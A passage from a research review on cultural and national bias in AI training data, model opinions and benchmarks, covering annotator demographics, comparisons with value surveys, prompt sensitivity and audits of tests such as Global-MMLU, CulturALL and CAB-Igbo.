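The formula can test whether noise alone would produce the observed ranking. Removing the noise in the English speakers' averages raises their correlation from 0.76 to 0.77. If Protestant Europeans had the same underlying correlation, their noisier averages would give a correlation of 0.77 × √0.68 = 0.64, close to the observed 0.65. The reliability of the labels is the same for every group, so it cancels out. The table repeats this calculation for the other groups, treating those with fewer than one annotation per item as having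 one.

| Where people had lived longest | Social acceptability: observed | Expected from noise alone | Hate speech: observed | Expected from noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confucian | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Baltic | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Protestant Europe | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Catholic Europe | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| West and South Asia | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
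| Orthodox Europe | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| African-Islamic | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Latin America | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.33 |

On social acceptability, every group matched the labels at least as well as expected from noise alone. On hate speech, English-speaking countries had a large observed lead, at 0.70, but the groups that matched less well than expected were all European. These figures are not evidence of a skew towards the West as a whole.

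The expected values are rough. If volunteers rated some items several times and others not at all, the averages for the rated items would be more reliable than assumed, and the expected correlations for small groups would be higher. The agreement figures for these groups are also uncertain, and low agreement can reflect real differences between the countries in a group as well as noise. The calculation therefore can't produce a corrected ranking, but it shows that the published ranking depends heavily on how many people from each group took part.

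A comparison of native and non-native English speakers is more reliable, because both groups are large. Non-native speakers' answers had a correlation of 0.62 with the social acceptability labels, compared with the 0.70 expected if noise were the only source of disagreement. For hate speech, the figures were 0.46 and 0.55. Noise doesn't fully explain the disagreement in either dataset, so both seem to fit native English speakers better. Either the non-native speakers held different opinions or they read some of the English differently, and the data can't show which.

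Santy and colleagues observe that the datasets reflect the people who first labelled them. Social Chemistry's annotators were largely American, and Dynahate's were mostly British. This suggests that a dataset's skew depends on who annotated it, and that other datasets could skew towards other groups.

Jigsaw's data and Perspective, Google's tool for scoring toxicity, show a similar pattern. Davani and colleagues found that Perspective's scores correlated most with the majority ratings from Latin America and the Arab countries, and least with those from Oceania and the Sinosphere. Jigsaw's original labels also matched the ratings from Oceania and the Sinosphere least. The researchers suggest that many of the original crowdworkers may have lived in the Global South. They also point out that raters in Oceania and the Sinosphere gave low ratings, whereas Jigsaw and Perspective gave high ones.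 This cannot be the whole explanation, because a constant difference in strictness does not affect a correlation. However, raters who seldom use the upper end of a scale produce less varied ratings, which can weaken the correlation.

### Individuals differ more than countries

These comparisons between groups leave out most of the variation in the ratings. In *Online Hate Interpretation Varies by Country, but More by Individual*, Salminen, Veronesi and colleagues (2018) collected 18,125 toxicity ratings from crowdworkers in 50 countries who rated the same comments. Differences between countries were highly significant, but ratings varied more between individuals.

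In the D3CODE companion paper, differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variance in offensiveness ratings, differences between countries for 2.9% and differences between regions for 0.7%. The rest came from the comments themselves and from whatever the statistical model did not capture. A rater's country is therefore a weak predictor of how strict that rater will be.

Davani and colleagues traced some of the individual variation to moral values. Participants who scored one point above their country's average on "care", a concern with avoiding harm to others, gave ratings 0.14 points higher. The researchers conclude that people's own values matter more than their country's norms. The evidence for this is weak, because the estimated effect of a country's average was larger, at 0.27, and was not statistically significant in a sample of only 21 countries.

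Knowing an annotator's demographic group has also done little to help models predict that person's labels. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) trained a model on 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 American annotators, with a separate component for each person. Adding components shared by people of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation did not significantly improve the predictions, and worked no better than adding components shared by randomly assigned groups. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) reported a similar result for large language models. Training on annotators' gender, age, race and education did not significantly improve predictions, while training on a person's own earlier labels improved them by a relatively large margin.

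Neither study tested the effect of country, and the annotators in the first were all American. The first study also gave its model each person's earlier labels before adding their group, and those labels may already reflect what the group has in common. Its title refers to the "ecological fallacy", the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. Its results are a good reason not to infer one person's opinion from their nationality, but they do not show that the average opinions of two countries are the same.

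The country share of 2.9% also comes from an unusual group of people, because D3CODE accepted only online participants who reported a high level of English. In Egypt or Brazil, such people are probably better educated and more familiar with American media than most people there, which may make them more like participants elsewhere. Comments in Arabic or Portuguese about local politics might divide the countries more. The researchers also chose many comments because they divided people, which probably increased the individual share.

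Even a small country share of the variance matters when many people from one country supply the labels, because hiring more of them reduces only chance variation, as the first section noted. The country and regional parts of the variance in their average stay at a combined 3.6%. With three independent raters from one country, the individual part is 39.5 ÷ 3 = 13.2%, so the choice of individuals matters more than the choice of country. With 11 raters the individual part equals the combined country and regional part, and with 100 it is only 0.4%. The label on a single item rated by three people may depend mostly on which three were chosen, but a dataset labeled by hundreds of annotators from a single country will consistently reflect that country's average strictness.

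## Comparisons of model answers with surveys of national populations

A model trained on text and ratings that over-represent some countries may also over-represent those countries' opinions in its answers. To test this, researchers ask a model questions from an international survey and compare its answers with those of people in each country.

Most of these researchers use the World Values Survey, which has run in waves since the 1980s and asks about subjects such as religion, family, politics and trust. *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) reports that the survey's samples represent all adults in private households and that most interviews take place face to face in people's homes. The survey therefore reaches many people whom an online recruitment platform would miss.

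### Measuring the distance

A researcher can ask a model the same question many times and count the answers, or read off the probability the model gives each option. Either method produces a set of percentages to compare with a country's. For answers on a scale, one suitable measure is the earth mover's distance, the average number of steps that answers would have to move along the scale to turn one set of percentages into the other. For a question with *K* options,

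distance = |*P*₁ − *Q*₁| + |*P*₂ − *Q*₂| + … + |*P*₍K−1₎ − *Q*₍K−1₎|,

where *P*₁ is the share of the model's answers in the first option, *P*₂ the share in the first two options together, and so on. The *Q*s are the same shares for the country.

*Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for a question about whether military rule would be a good way to govern. The table leaves out people who refused to answer and adds Sarvam-M, a model made for Indian users.

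| Military rule would be | India | United States | Sarvam-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very bad | 21% | 64% | 99% |
| Somewhat bad | 14% | 19% | 1% |
| Somewhat good | 28% | 13% | 0% |
| Very good | 37% | 4% | 0% |

The model's distance is 0.35 + 0.17 + 0.04 = 0.56 steps from the United States and 0.78 + 0.65 + 0.37 = 1.80 steps from India. The two countries are 1.24 steps apart, so Americans are closer to Indians on this question than the Indian model is. But the model doesn't closely resemble Americans either, since more than a third of them chose something other than "very bad". Refusals made up 19% of the Indian sample, and leaving them out assumes that these people would have answered like the rest of the sample.

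### The first comparisons

Atari and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each survey question from OpenAI's GPT and compared them with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations, using 262 variables. GPT's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group including Canada, Great Britain, Australia and Germany. They were farthest from those of countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. On some of the underlying dimensions in the data, however, GPT was an outlier relative to every country.

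The researchers then correlated GPT's answers with each country's average answers to measure how closely they matched. The match weakened as a country's cultural distance from the United States increased, with a correlation of −0.70 across 49 nations.

The distances came from an index that Muthukrishna and colleagues published in 2020. It adapts a statistic from population genetics, treating survey questions like genes and answers like variants of a gene. In its simplest form, for one question and two countries,

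index = (*T* − *W*) ÷ *T*.

*W* is the chance that two random people from the same country give different answers, averaged over the two countries. *T* is the same chance for two people drawn from an equal mix of both countries. The index is 0 if the countries have identical percentages, and 1 if everyone within each country gives the same answer but that answer differs between the countries. On military rule, two Indians would differ 72% of the time and two Americans 54%, so *W* is 63%. *T* is 71%, which gives an index of about 0.11. Even on this sharply dividing question, 89% of the variation is within countries. An overall distance combines results from many questions.

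The index is built from the World Values Survey. If GPT answers the survey somewhat like an American, countries that answer it differently from Americans will almost automatically look different from GPT. The correlation of −0.70 therefore adds little to the finding that GPT is close to the United States. GPT's similarity to a country also correlated at 0.85 with the logarithm of income per person, so cultural closeness to America is hard to separate from wealth.

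Two psychological tasks in the same study avoid the overlap. In one, GPT had to pick the two most closely related of three things, such as shampoo, hair and beard. Hair and beard belong to the same category, while shampoo is used on hair. WEIRD populations tend to pair things by category, and GPT's answers were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. In the other task, GPT listed ways an average person might complete the sentence "I am…". It favoured personal traits over family and social roles, as WEIRD people do. The human data for the first task are less representative than the survey's, because nearly all of them came from people who did the task on a website.

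Other researchers have used the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which reduces ten survey questions to two coordinates. One axis runs from traditional to secular values and the other from "survival" to "self-expression" values (*Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, 2026). The questions cover topics such as trust, national pride, the importance of God and whether abortion is justifiable. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), Tao and colleagues placed five GPT models on a map of 107 countries. Nguyen and Ahmad, who later repeated the test, report in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) that those models clustered near English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

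Durmus and colleagues (2023) created GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of questions from the World Values Survey and Pew's Global Attitudes surveys, with the percentage of respondents in each country who chose each answer. They score the similarity between a model's answers and a country's as one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, which the FineWeb-CLaR audit also used to compare regional text. This score ignores the order of the options, so it treats "somewhat bad" and "very good" as equally far from "very bad". Nguyen and Ahmad report that gaps between countries persisted in the GlobalOpinionQA study even when the researchers told the model which country to represent.

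### Newer models, local models and other languages

In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) found differences between countries in much newer models. They asked ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, 47 questions from the European Social Survey and compared the answers with those of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. They avoided the World Values Survey partly because models have probably seen its questions and results in training. Other researchers have also questioned whether its value scales measure the same thing outside rich democracies.

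To score each question, the study divides the gap between the model's answer and the person's by the number of options, then subtracts the result from one. Averaged over the ten models, Swedes matched the models most closely and Bulgarians least, with scores 0.09 apart. This difference was larger than for any social trait in the study, including religion, where Protestants and Muslims were 0.05 apart. Richer and better-educated people also matched the models better, but giving every country the same social mix barely changed the differences between countries. A person's country alone explained 7% to 28% of the variation in individual scores, depending on the model.

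These scores are better for comparing countries than for ranking models, because a model that chooses the middle of the scale is never very far from anyone's answer. Claude Opus 4.7, which had the highest average score, tended to do this.

Models built for a non-Western country have not reliably matched its opinions. Agarwal and colleagues compared six models made for India with six global ones on 94 questions on which Indians and Americans differ. For each question, they subtracted a model's similarity to the United States from its similarity to India and divided by the largest possible difference, so that −1 is fully American and 1 is fully Indian. Sarvam-M scored about −0.22, further towards the United States than the French model it was based on. Three of the six Indian models leaned significantly towards American opinion, and the other three scored near zero, with no significant lean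 towards India. On the cultural map, the United States was closer to India than any of the six Indian models was.

Developers made several of these models by further training global models on Indian-language text. The results are therefore good evidence that this later training is not enough, but they provide little evidence about a model trained mostly on Indian text from the start.

In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tested whether models that are better at a language also match its speakers' opinions better. They asked nine models, in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese, to imagine surveying random people on a topic and to write their replies. Another model labelled each reply as for or against, and the researchers correlated the shares in favour with survey results. In Google's Gemma family, models with better language skills matched opinion better in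 all four languages. In OpenAI's family, models with better language skills matched opinion less well in English and Portuguese, and the relationship was not significant in Danish or Dutch.

All nine models matched American opinion better than local opinion in English and Portuguese, but only one did in Danish and none did in Dutch. For English, "local" meant other English-speaking countries, such as Kenya and the United Kingdom. Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that text in a language spoken mainly in one country gives a model a more uniform picture of local values. Two languages from rich European countries are limited evidence for this, and Japanese would be a better test. The method also measures what a model predicts people will say, which may differ from the opinion it gives when a user asks for one.

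Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared a multilingual model's moral judgements in several languages with survey data. The judgements varied by language but still matched WEIRD countries best.

### Sensitivity to wording and format

The main objection to these comparisons is that a model's answers depend heavily on how researchers ask the questions. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for an option's text instead of its number. Neither change alters a question's meaning, yet the models' answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

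They found similar instability in a simulated hiring task, where models compared versions of cover letters rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking the models to give an explanation before a rating significantly changed their preferences on three of six cultural dimensions.

Mazeika and colleagues forced GPT-4o to choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that it valued some nationalities above others. Khan and colleagues also found unequal preferences when they offered four options with no neutral one. When they added "no preference", GPT-4o chose it in every comparison among 11 countries. The ranking of nationalities clearly depended on the answer options offered. This does not prove that the model is impartial, since a developer could train it to give the neutral answer while some bias still affects decisions without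 one.

Nguyen and Ahmad asked 12 models the cultural map's ten questions, using 30 different introductions. Changing the tone from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, a distance comparable to that between countries. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its original answer about homosexuality in 25 of 29 rewordings. Two models could not be placed on the map because they refused some questions. One of them, AceGPT, which was built for Arabic speakers, refused the question on national pride.

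For each pair of model and question, they also divided the noise from wording and random sampling by the spread between models. The noise was larger than the spread in 49 of 117 pairs. This is a good reason not to say that one model is more Swedish than another, but a weaker reason to doubt that all the models share a bias. If all 12 gave similarly Western answers, the spread between them would be small and the ratio of noise to spread would be high.

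Researchers can reduce the problem by averaging over formats. Agarwal and colleagues presented each opinion question with its options in up to 24 orders. Nguyen and Ahmad averaged over ten wordings. All ten models they could place on the map, four of them Chinese, were in its self-expressive half. This only loosely confirms the earlier results, because the models were widely scattered within that half.

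Rystrøm and colleagues respond to the objection by comparing whole distributions of answers and adjusting for how consistently a model repeats itself. The models they tested were less consistent than repeated samples of human respondents. More consistent answers also matched survey results better, so noise can make a model's answers look less like a population's.

Another reply is to study models' internal calculations instead of their answers to a questionnaire. *The Culture Within* (2026) measured how similarly models represent 43 countries internally and compared this with how similarly people in those countries answer the World Values Survey. Across 903 pairs of countries, the correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.52 at the layers examined, while geographical distance alone gave 0.25. The models had therefore learned something systematic about national values, although a model can represent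 a country accurately without expressing that country's opinions by default.

The objection most weakens precise claims based on one format, such as a single model's coordinates. A general lean towards rich Western countries is better supported, because it appears in studies that used different questions, languages and scoring methods. Khan and colleagues themselves say that their work does not show such evaluations to be fundamentally invalid.

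### Asking a model to answer as a member of a group

Asking a model that leans Western by default to answer like an Indian may have little effect. In the experiments by Agarwal and colleagues, telling the Indian models that they were an average person in India moved their scores by only 0.02 on the scale from −1 to 1, and asking in Hindi moved them by 0.06.

Khan and colleagues prompted five models to answer as people from 15 countries. The average distance between a model and a human population was 6.14 times the average distance between two human populations, or 1.94 times when software optimized the prompts. These ratios probably exaggerate the models' error because the human figures are national averages, which tend to lie near the middle of a scale, while a model usually picks one option. By this measure, a real Indian respondent could also be further from the Indian average than the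 Brazilian average is.

Models can also make countries look too similar. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), models' answers for different countries were very close together, near the middle of nearly every scale. Newer models may distinguish countries better. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and two other models on 40 countries and found that they could locate countries' current values but were unreliable on how those values had changed. Their accuracy on current values could partly reflect memory of published survey results, in which case a model might do worse on questions that have not appeared in surveys.

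In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) applied the same approach to annotation, grouping people by race, gender, age and education instead of country. They had 23 models rate how polite, intimate or offensive texts were, and used the earth mover's distance to compare these ratings with those of 971 people. When the models were given no instructions about identity, most models' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated annotators.

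The researchers then told the models to answer as, for example, a Black annotator. This improved the match for every group in models that had only pretraining. In models further trained to follow instructions, the kind people normally use, it slightly improved the match with White annotators and men but worsened it with Black and Asian annotators and women. The match worsened most for ratings of offensiveness. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated texts 0.05 more offensive than average, but telling these models to answer as a Black annotator raised their ratings by 0.08. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, but telling the models to answer as a woman raised their ratings by 0.04.

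The average loss for Black annotators across all three tasks was small, at 0.03 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. Each text also had only about six human ratings, so the comparison for any one text and group is rough. Still, a dataset builder would most likely use this method to fill in for groups missing from the annotator pool, and those are the groups it can misrepresent.

### Models in place of human participants

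Some social scientists have proposed using models as cheap survey participants. Nguyen and Ahmad trace the idea to Argyle and colleagues (2022), who gave GPT-3 demographic descriptions and reproduced patterns of answers from an American election survey. They also cite Bisbee and colleagues (2024), who found that model answers can match human averages and still be unreliable for statistical inference, and Abdurahman and colleagues (2024), who found that model answers vary too little.

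If a model's answers vary less than people's, a chance difference between groups can appear statistically significant. Suppose that human answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 20 points and a model's have one of 10. A researcher compares two groups of 1,000 and finds that their averages differ by one point. For human answers, the standard error of that difference is 0.89 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. For the model's answers, the standard error is 0.45 points, and the same difference would pass the usual test of statistical significance.

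Running the model more times, like hiring more annotators from the same pool, would make the result look more certain without making it more accurate. Using a model is also most tempting when people are hard to recruit, as with the Chinese participants whom researchers struggled to find on Prolific. Models often match such populations worst, and without human answers for comparison, a researcher could not measure the error.

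### What causes the match, and whether it is desirable

Atari and colleagues think GPT's resemblance to WEIRD populations most likely comes from training text that WEIRD people wrote. A survey comparison cannot confirm this because it tests only the finished model, which also reflects the answers developers chose to reward during post-training. For example, training a model to support equal rights for gay people will move it towards Swedish opinion and away from Pakistani opinion, whoever wrote the pretraining text.

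Nguyen and Ahmad doubt the training-data explanation because Alibaba's Qwen models were trained on a great deal of Chinese text but still gave self-expressive answers. This evidence is weak, since Qwen was also trained on English text and the researchers asked every question in English. The Danish and Dutch results fit the explanation better, but neither they nor the Qwen results separate the effect of training text from that of post-training. To separate them, researchers would have to change one and keep the rest of the training the same.

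A large distance between a model's answers and a country's average is not necessarily a fault. Of the Indians who answered the question on military rule, 65% called such rule somewhat or very good. A model would match India better if it endorsed military rule, but many Indians, including most of the other 35%, would presumably not want it to. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* therefore also compares models' answers with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and three regional charters, which set a standard independent of any national average.

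The case for making a model's answers match those of a national population is strongest when a user asks what people in that country think, because an answer that doesn't match is then inaccurate. It is weaker when a user asks for advice, because most variation in values lies within countries, so the national average may be far from the user's own view.

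## Audits and re-tests of benchmarks

Unlike survey questions about values, nearly all benchmark questions have a correct answer, and the people who write the benchmark decide what it is. The audit of web text found that some regions have no benchmark for many areas of life. Existing benchmarks can favour one culture through their topics, the answers they count as correct, the way their questions are translated, and their graders.

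MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, includes US history and US law, which students elsewhere have less reason to learn. In its questions on moral scenarios, the model must judge by "moral standards in the US", so an answer that follows another country's standards can count as wrong.

Questions carried over from another country may have no sensible local answer. BLEnD, a test of everyday knowledge, includes the question "What is the main dish for Thanksgiving in Northern Nigeria?" Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* that people there do not celebrate Thanksgiving.

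A grader can also miss an error that local people would notice. In an experiment reported in *JuICE* (2026), a chatbot wrote that modern Korean bakeries sometimes put black garlic in chocolate truffles or ice cream. An automated check accepted the answer because it fitted the documented fact that garlic bread in South Korea is often sweet. Korean annotators marked it as an error because Korean bakeries make no such desserts.

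### Western knowledge in MMLU

Developers often translate MMLU to test models in other languages. For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) had 200 annotators review 2,850 of the English questions, 50 from each subject, to find out how much of the benchmark depends on a particular culture. At least three annotators judged whether each question required knowledge of a culture, a region or a dialect of English. The researchers labelled a question culturally sensitive if at least half of its annotators chose the same kind of knowledge.

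Of the sampled questions, 792 (28%) were culturally sensitive. Just over half of these required only geographic knowledge, and about a third only cultural knowledge. Among questions with a single culture tag, 86.5% were Western, 4.0% South Asian and 1.1% African. Nearly three-quarters of the Western ones required knowledge of the United States. Among questions with a single region tag, 64.5% concerned North America and 20.4% Europe.

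Singh and colleagues write in their introduction that 28% of the questions require knowledge of Western cultures, but their own counts give a lower figure. If about 85% of the 792 culturally sensitive questions are Western, those Western questions make up roughly 24% of the sample. The Western share is about 11% if we count only questions that require cultural knowledge and leave out geography. Culturally sensitive questions make up 68% of the humanities questions but only about 3% of those in science, mathematics and engineering.

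Singh and colleagues then ranked 14 models in 42 languages, first on the whole sample and then separately on the culturally sensitive questions and the remaining ones. On the culturally sensitive questions, an average of 5.7 models per language changed rank, moving 7.3 places in total. On the remaining questions, an average of 3.4 models changed rank, moving 3.7 places in total. The researchers conclude that cultural sensitivity significantly affects rankings.

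This comparison exaggerates the effect, because each part also contributes to the overall score. If *S* is a model's score on the sensitive questions and *N* its score on the others, its overall score is 0.28*S* + 0.72*N*. Subtracting the overall score from each part gives

*S* − overall = 0.72(*S* − *N*)

*N* − overall = −0.28(*S* − *N*).

The score on the sensitive questions is therefore always about 2.6 times as far from the overall score as the score on the other questions is. This would be true even if the researchers had chosen the 792 questions at random, so rankings on the smaller set would usually move more, whatever its content. Singh and colleagues also report that rankings moved more on the sensitive questions in a smaller version with 200 questions of each kind. That version avoids the problem of unequal size but leaves more room for chance.

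The sensitive questions also cover different subjects from the others. Humanities and social sciences make up 82% of them, while science, mathematics and engineering make up 45% of the rest. A model that is better at history than at physics would therefore rank higher on the sensitive questions even if it had no cultural advantage. Models scored higher on the sensitive questions (66.8% against 61.6% for the large open models), probably because they do better in the humanities. The audit is good evidence that MMLU's cultural content is mostly Western and largely American, but weaker evidence that this content changes which model ranks first.

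### What translated tests measure

For Global-MMLU, professional editors working on four languages changed an average of 38.5% of the machine-translated questions in the review set. Such edits can correct a question's wording, but they do not make its subject more relevant to speakers of the language, so a question about US law would still test knowledge of US law even if it were translated perfectly into Hindi.

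Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, surveyed 2,024 papers from 2021 to 2024. English was the most common language even though they excluded English-only benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks (61.4%) were not translations, and human translators produced another 13.2%. Institutions in China, India, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States accounted for at least 40% of the benchmarks, and China's share rose from 10.4% to 16.4% over the period.

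Wu and colleagues also compared 30 models' benchmark rankings with their rankings on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two models' answers. In Chinese, the correlation was 0.68 for CMMLU, which uses questions from Chinese exams, but only 0.47 for machine-translated MMLU and 0.49 for Global-MMLU, which uses human translations. They conclude that developers need localized tests.

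Their other results complicate this conclusion. Chinese translations of a science test and a mathematics test had correlations of 0.82 and 0.86, higher than the native exam's, so a test's subject mattered at least as much as whether it was translated. Replacing machine translation with human translation raised the correlation only slightly, by less than 0.03 in each of five languages. The native comparison also covers only Chinese, and Arena voters are not a representative sample of Chinese speakers.

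Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, made a more careful comparison. They tested 29 models on machine-translated MMLU and on native tests in Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian. Good models tend to do well on every test, so two rankings can agree even if the tests have little in common. To allow for this, the researchers first predicted each model's native score from its size and its score on Belebele, a reading test in the same language. They then added the translated MMLU score to see whether it improved the prediction:

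native score = *a* + *b* × log(size) + *c* × reading score + *d* × translated score.

The table gives the agreement between rankings as Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The third column is the additional share of the variation in native scores that the translated score explained. A result counts as robust if it held up when the researchers resampled the models and left out each model family in turn.

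| Native test | Rank agreement | Additional variation explained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish university entrance and professional exams | 0.89 | 12.8% | Robust |
| Estonian school exams | 0.88 | 2.4% | Robust |
| INCLUDE, Lithuanian | 0.87 | 7.6% | Robust |
| Norwegian broadcaster's quiz | 0.85 | 4.1% | Robust |
| Danish citizenship and residence tests | 0.82 | 0.9% | Marginal |
| INCLUDE, Estonian | 0.72 | 5.9% | Marginal |
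| SwedishFacts | 0.51 | 3.5% | Not significant |

If there are no ties, a tau of 0.89 means the two tests put about 94% of model pairs in the same order, and 0.51 means about 75%. Translated MMLU agreed most with native tests that covered similar school subjects, and least with SwedishFacts, which asks about Swedish people and events. But local content did not always prevent agreement, as the Norwegian quiz shows. SwedishFacts was also the only test without answer options, so its format may explain some of the difference.

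The high figures are less reassuring for someone choosing between good models. The 29 models ranged from under 2 billion parameters to over 70 billion, and almost any test will separate the extremes. For the last three tests in the table, only three of the top five models were the same in both rankings. Similar rankings also don't imply similar scores, since every model could score 30 points lower on the native test without changing the ranking. All five languages are European, so the results may not apply to languages such as Yoruba or Bengali, whose speakers' schooling and daily life may overlap less with what MMLU covers.

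### Tests written within a culture

BLEnD uses questions that local people wrote about everyday life, while INCLUDE collects questions from local exams in 44 languages. In *CulturALL*, Lin, Lyu and colleagues (2026) describe both as dominated by encyclopedic trivia. Their own test has 2,610 questions about practical situations, such as travel and shopping, in 14 languages and 51 countries and regions.

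OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a test of 2,278 questions that 261 Indian experts wrote and reviewed in 12 languages, including Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The experts also wrote weighted criteria for each answer, and a model checks which ones a response meets. Uzor and colleagues built the test CAB-Igbo from 296 questions about the Igbo people of southern Nigeria, on subjects such as kinship, funerals and proverbs. Native speakers checked every question, and the researchers changed or removed any they could not agree on.

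Top models already score close to the maximum on some of these tests. In November 2025, OpenAI described translated MMLU as saturated, with the top models clustered at high scores. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) lists a score of 95.0% on the culture-specific part of JMMMU-Pro, a Japanese test that combines images and text. Scores on other tests still left plenty of room for improvement.

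| Test | Format | Highest score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| JMMMU-Pro, culture-specific part | Images and text | 95.0% | Gemini 3 Pro |
| CAB-Igbo, 59 questions | Multiple choice | 97.2% | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| CAB-Igbo, same 59 questions | Open-ended | 26.0% | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| CulturALL | Short answers | 44.5% | Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search |

Newer models have replaced all of these, so the lower scores probably understate what the best models can now do. OpenAI said its models still had substantial room for improvement on IndQA, but that assessment also dates from 2025.

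Scores are low partly because of how the researchers chose the questions. OpenAI kept only questions that most of its strongest models at the time failed to answer acceptably. Lin and colleagues had people make easy questions harder, then removed any that all 15 of their model set-ups answered correctly. A score of 44.5% on CulturALL therefore does not mean that the model would fail more than half of ordinary requests. OpenAI also warns that its filtering could disadvantage its own models relative to other companies' models, and that scores in different Indian languages are not comparable because the questions differ.

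Local authorship is also a matter of degree. Of the fifteen volunteers who worked on CulturALL, those responsible for Korean, Spanish, English and Japanese were Chinese nationals who had studied the language, and the one responsible for Japanese had lived in Japan for a year. The researchers also collected posts from Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform, and used GPT-4o to translate them into other languages and draft questions from them. Some questions about Spanish-speaking countries may therefore reflect what Chinese visitors notice there. IndQA has a stronger claim to local authorship, although an American company decided how to filter the questions.

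When Lin and colleagues translated CulturALL's questions into English, the best model's accuracy fell from 44.5% to 36.4%, even though models are usually strongest in English. Local words and phrases in the original questions may have helped the model recognize which country a question was about. GPT-4o's translations could also have introduced errors, though human reviewers checked them.

### Recognizing an answer and explaining it

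CAB-Igbo asks each question twice, once with four options and once without. On the 59 questions that a human expert graded, Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the right option 97.2% of the time but gave a fully correct explanation only 26.0% of the time. For GPT-4o mini, the figures were 87.0% and 2.3%. None of the other six models explained more than 4.5% of the answers correctly.

Random guessing explains very little of this gap. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest from four options, its score will be *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so it must know 96.3% of the answers to score 97.2%. The models must have recognized the right options or rejected the wrong ones. Some wrong options were easy to reject. For a proverb about sharing first with the extended family, one wrong option was that people must divide resources into equal individual portions to promote "absolute egalitarianism". The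 order of the options also significantly affected accuracy for four of the eight models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The open-ended scores may be too harsh. One linguist graded every answer, so nobody knows how far another Igbo speaker would have agreed. The models had only two to four sentences to explain each practice, and partly correct explanations did not count towards the 26.0%. But stricter grading is unlikely to explain all of the 71-point gap. Uzor and colleagues also cite a Malaysian test that found a large gap between the two formats.

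Language affected scores differently in each format. Llama 3.3 70B scored 99.0% on the multiple-choice questions in English but 46.1% in Igbo. In the open-ended format, six of the eight models showed no significant change in cultural accuracy when the researchers asked for answers in Igbo, because most were already doing badly in English and would have needed more than better Igbo grammar to improve. Only Gemini 2.0 Flash's cultural accuracy improved in Igbo.

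### Facts and their use

A high score on cultural facts is a poor guide to whether a model can use them. In one of CulturALL's examples, a user asks in Chinese for advice about flowers in late August. To answer well, the model must infer that a festival is approaching, recall what different flowers mean and choose a suitable one. A model could recall the meanings correctly and still overlook the festival. GPT-4o failed in the same way in the earlier example, where it had learned the usual colour of a Japanese pumpkin but did not mention it when asked in Japanese.

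The case for testing facts is that a model cannot use information it has not learned. Factual questions are also easy to grade, and people within a culture are more likely to agree on the date of a festival than on whether a story set in that culture feels right. If the questions are sound, a low score therefore indicates a real problem.

CulturALL's results suggest that models still fail partly because they lack facts. Access to web search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 37.9% to 44.5%. More reasoning raised its accuracy from 39.3% to 44.5% but made almost no difference to GPT-5. Neither comparison fully separates a lack of facts from a failure to use them, because a model that reasons for longer may also search better. To separate them, researchers could test a model on each necessary fact individually, then count how often it fails the task despite getting every fact right.

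The evidence supports treating factual knowledge of a culture as necessary but not sufficient. A developer could reasonably reject a model for Igbo users because it failed the multiple-choice test, but should not approve one just because it passed. Testing whether a model can use what it knows usually requires grading free text, and researchers increasingly use another model to do the grading.

### Language models as judges of cultural content

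*JuICE* tests whether an LLM judge can find cultural and linguistic errors in longer answers. The researchers collected 1,050 stories, creative ideas and pieces of advice that models wrote for users in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Two native speakers and two models independently marked errors in each answer. Native speakers then checked the marked passages, and the researchers kept the 7,470 that every checker considered wrong.

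Ten models then searched for these errors. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 55% of them, but only 46% of the passages it flagged matched a recorded error. Its F1 score, which combines the two rates, was 0.51. No model detected more than 48% of the errors that people had originally found.

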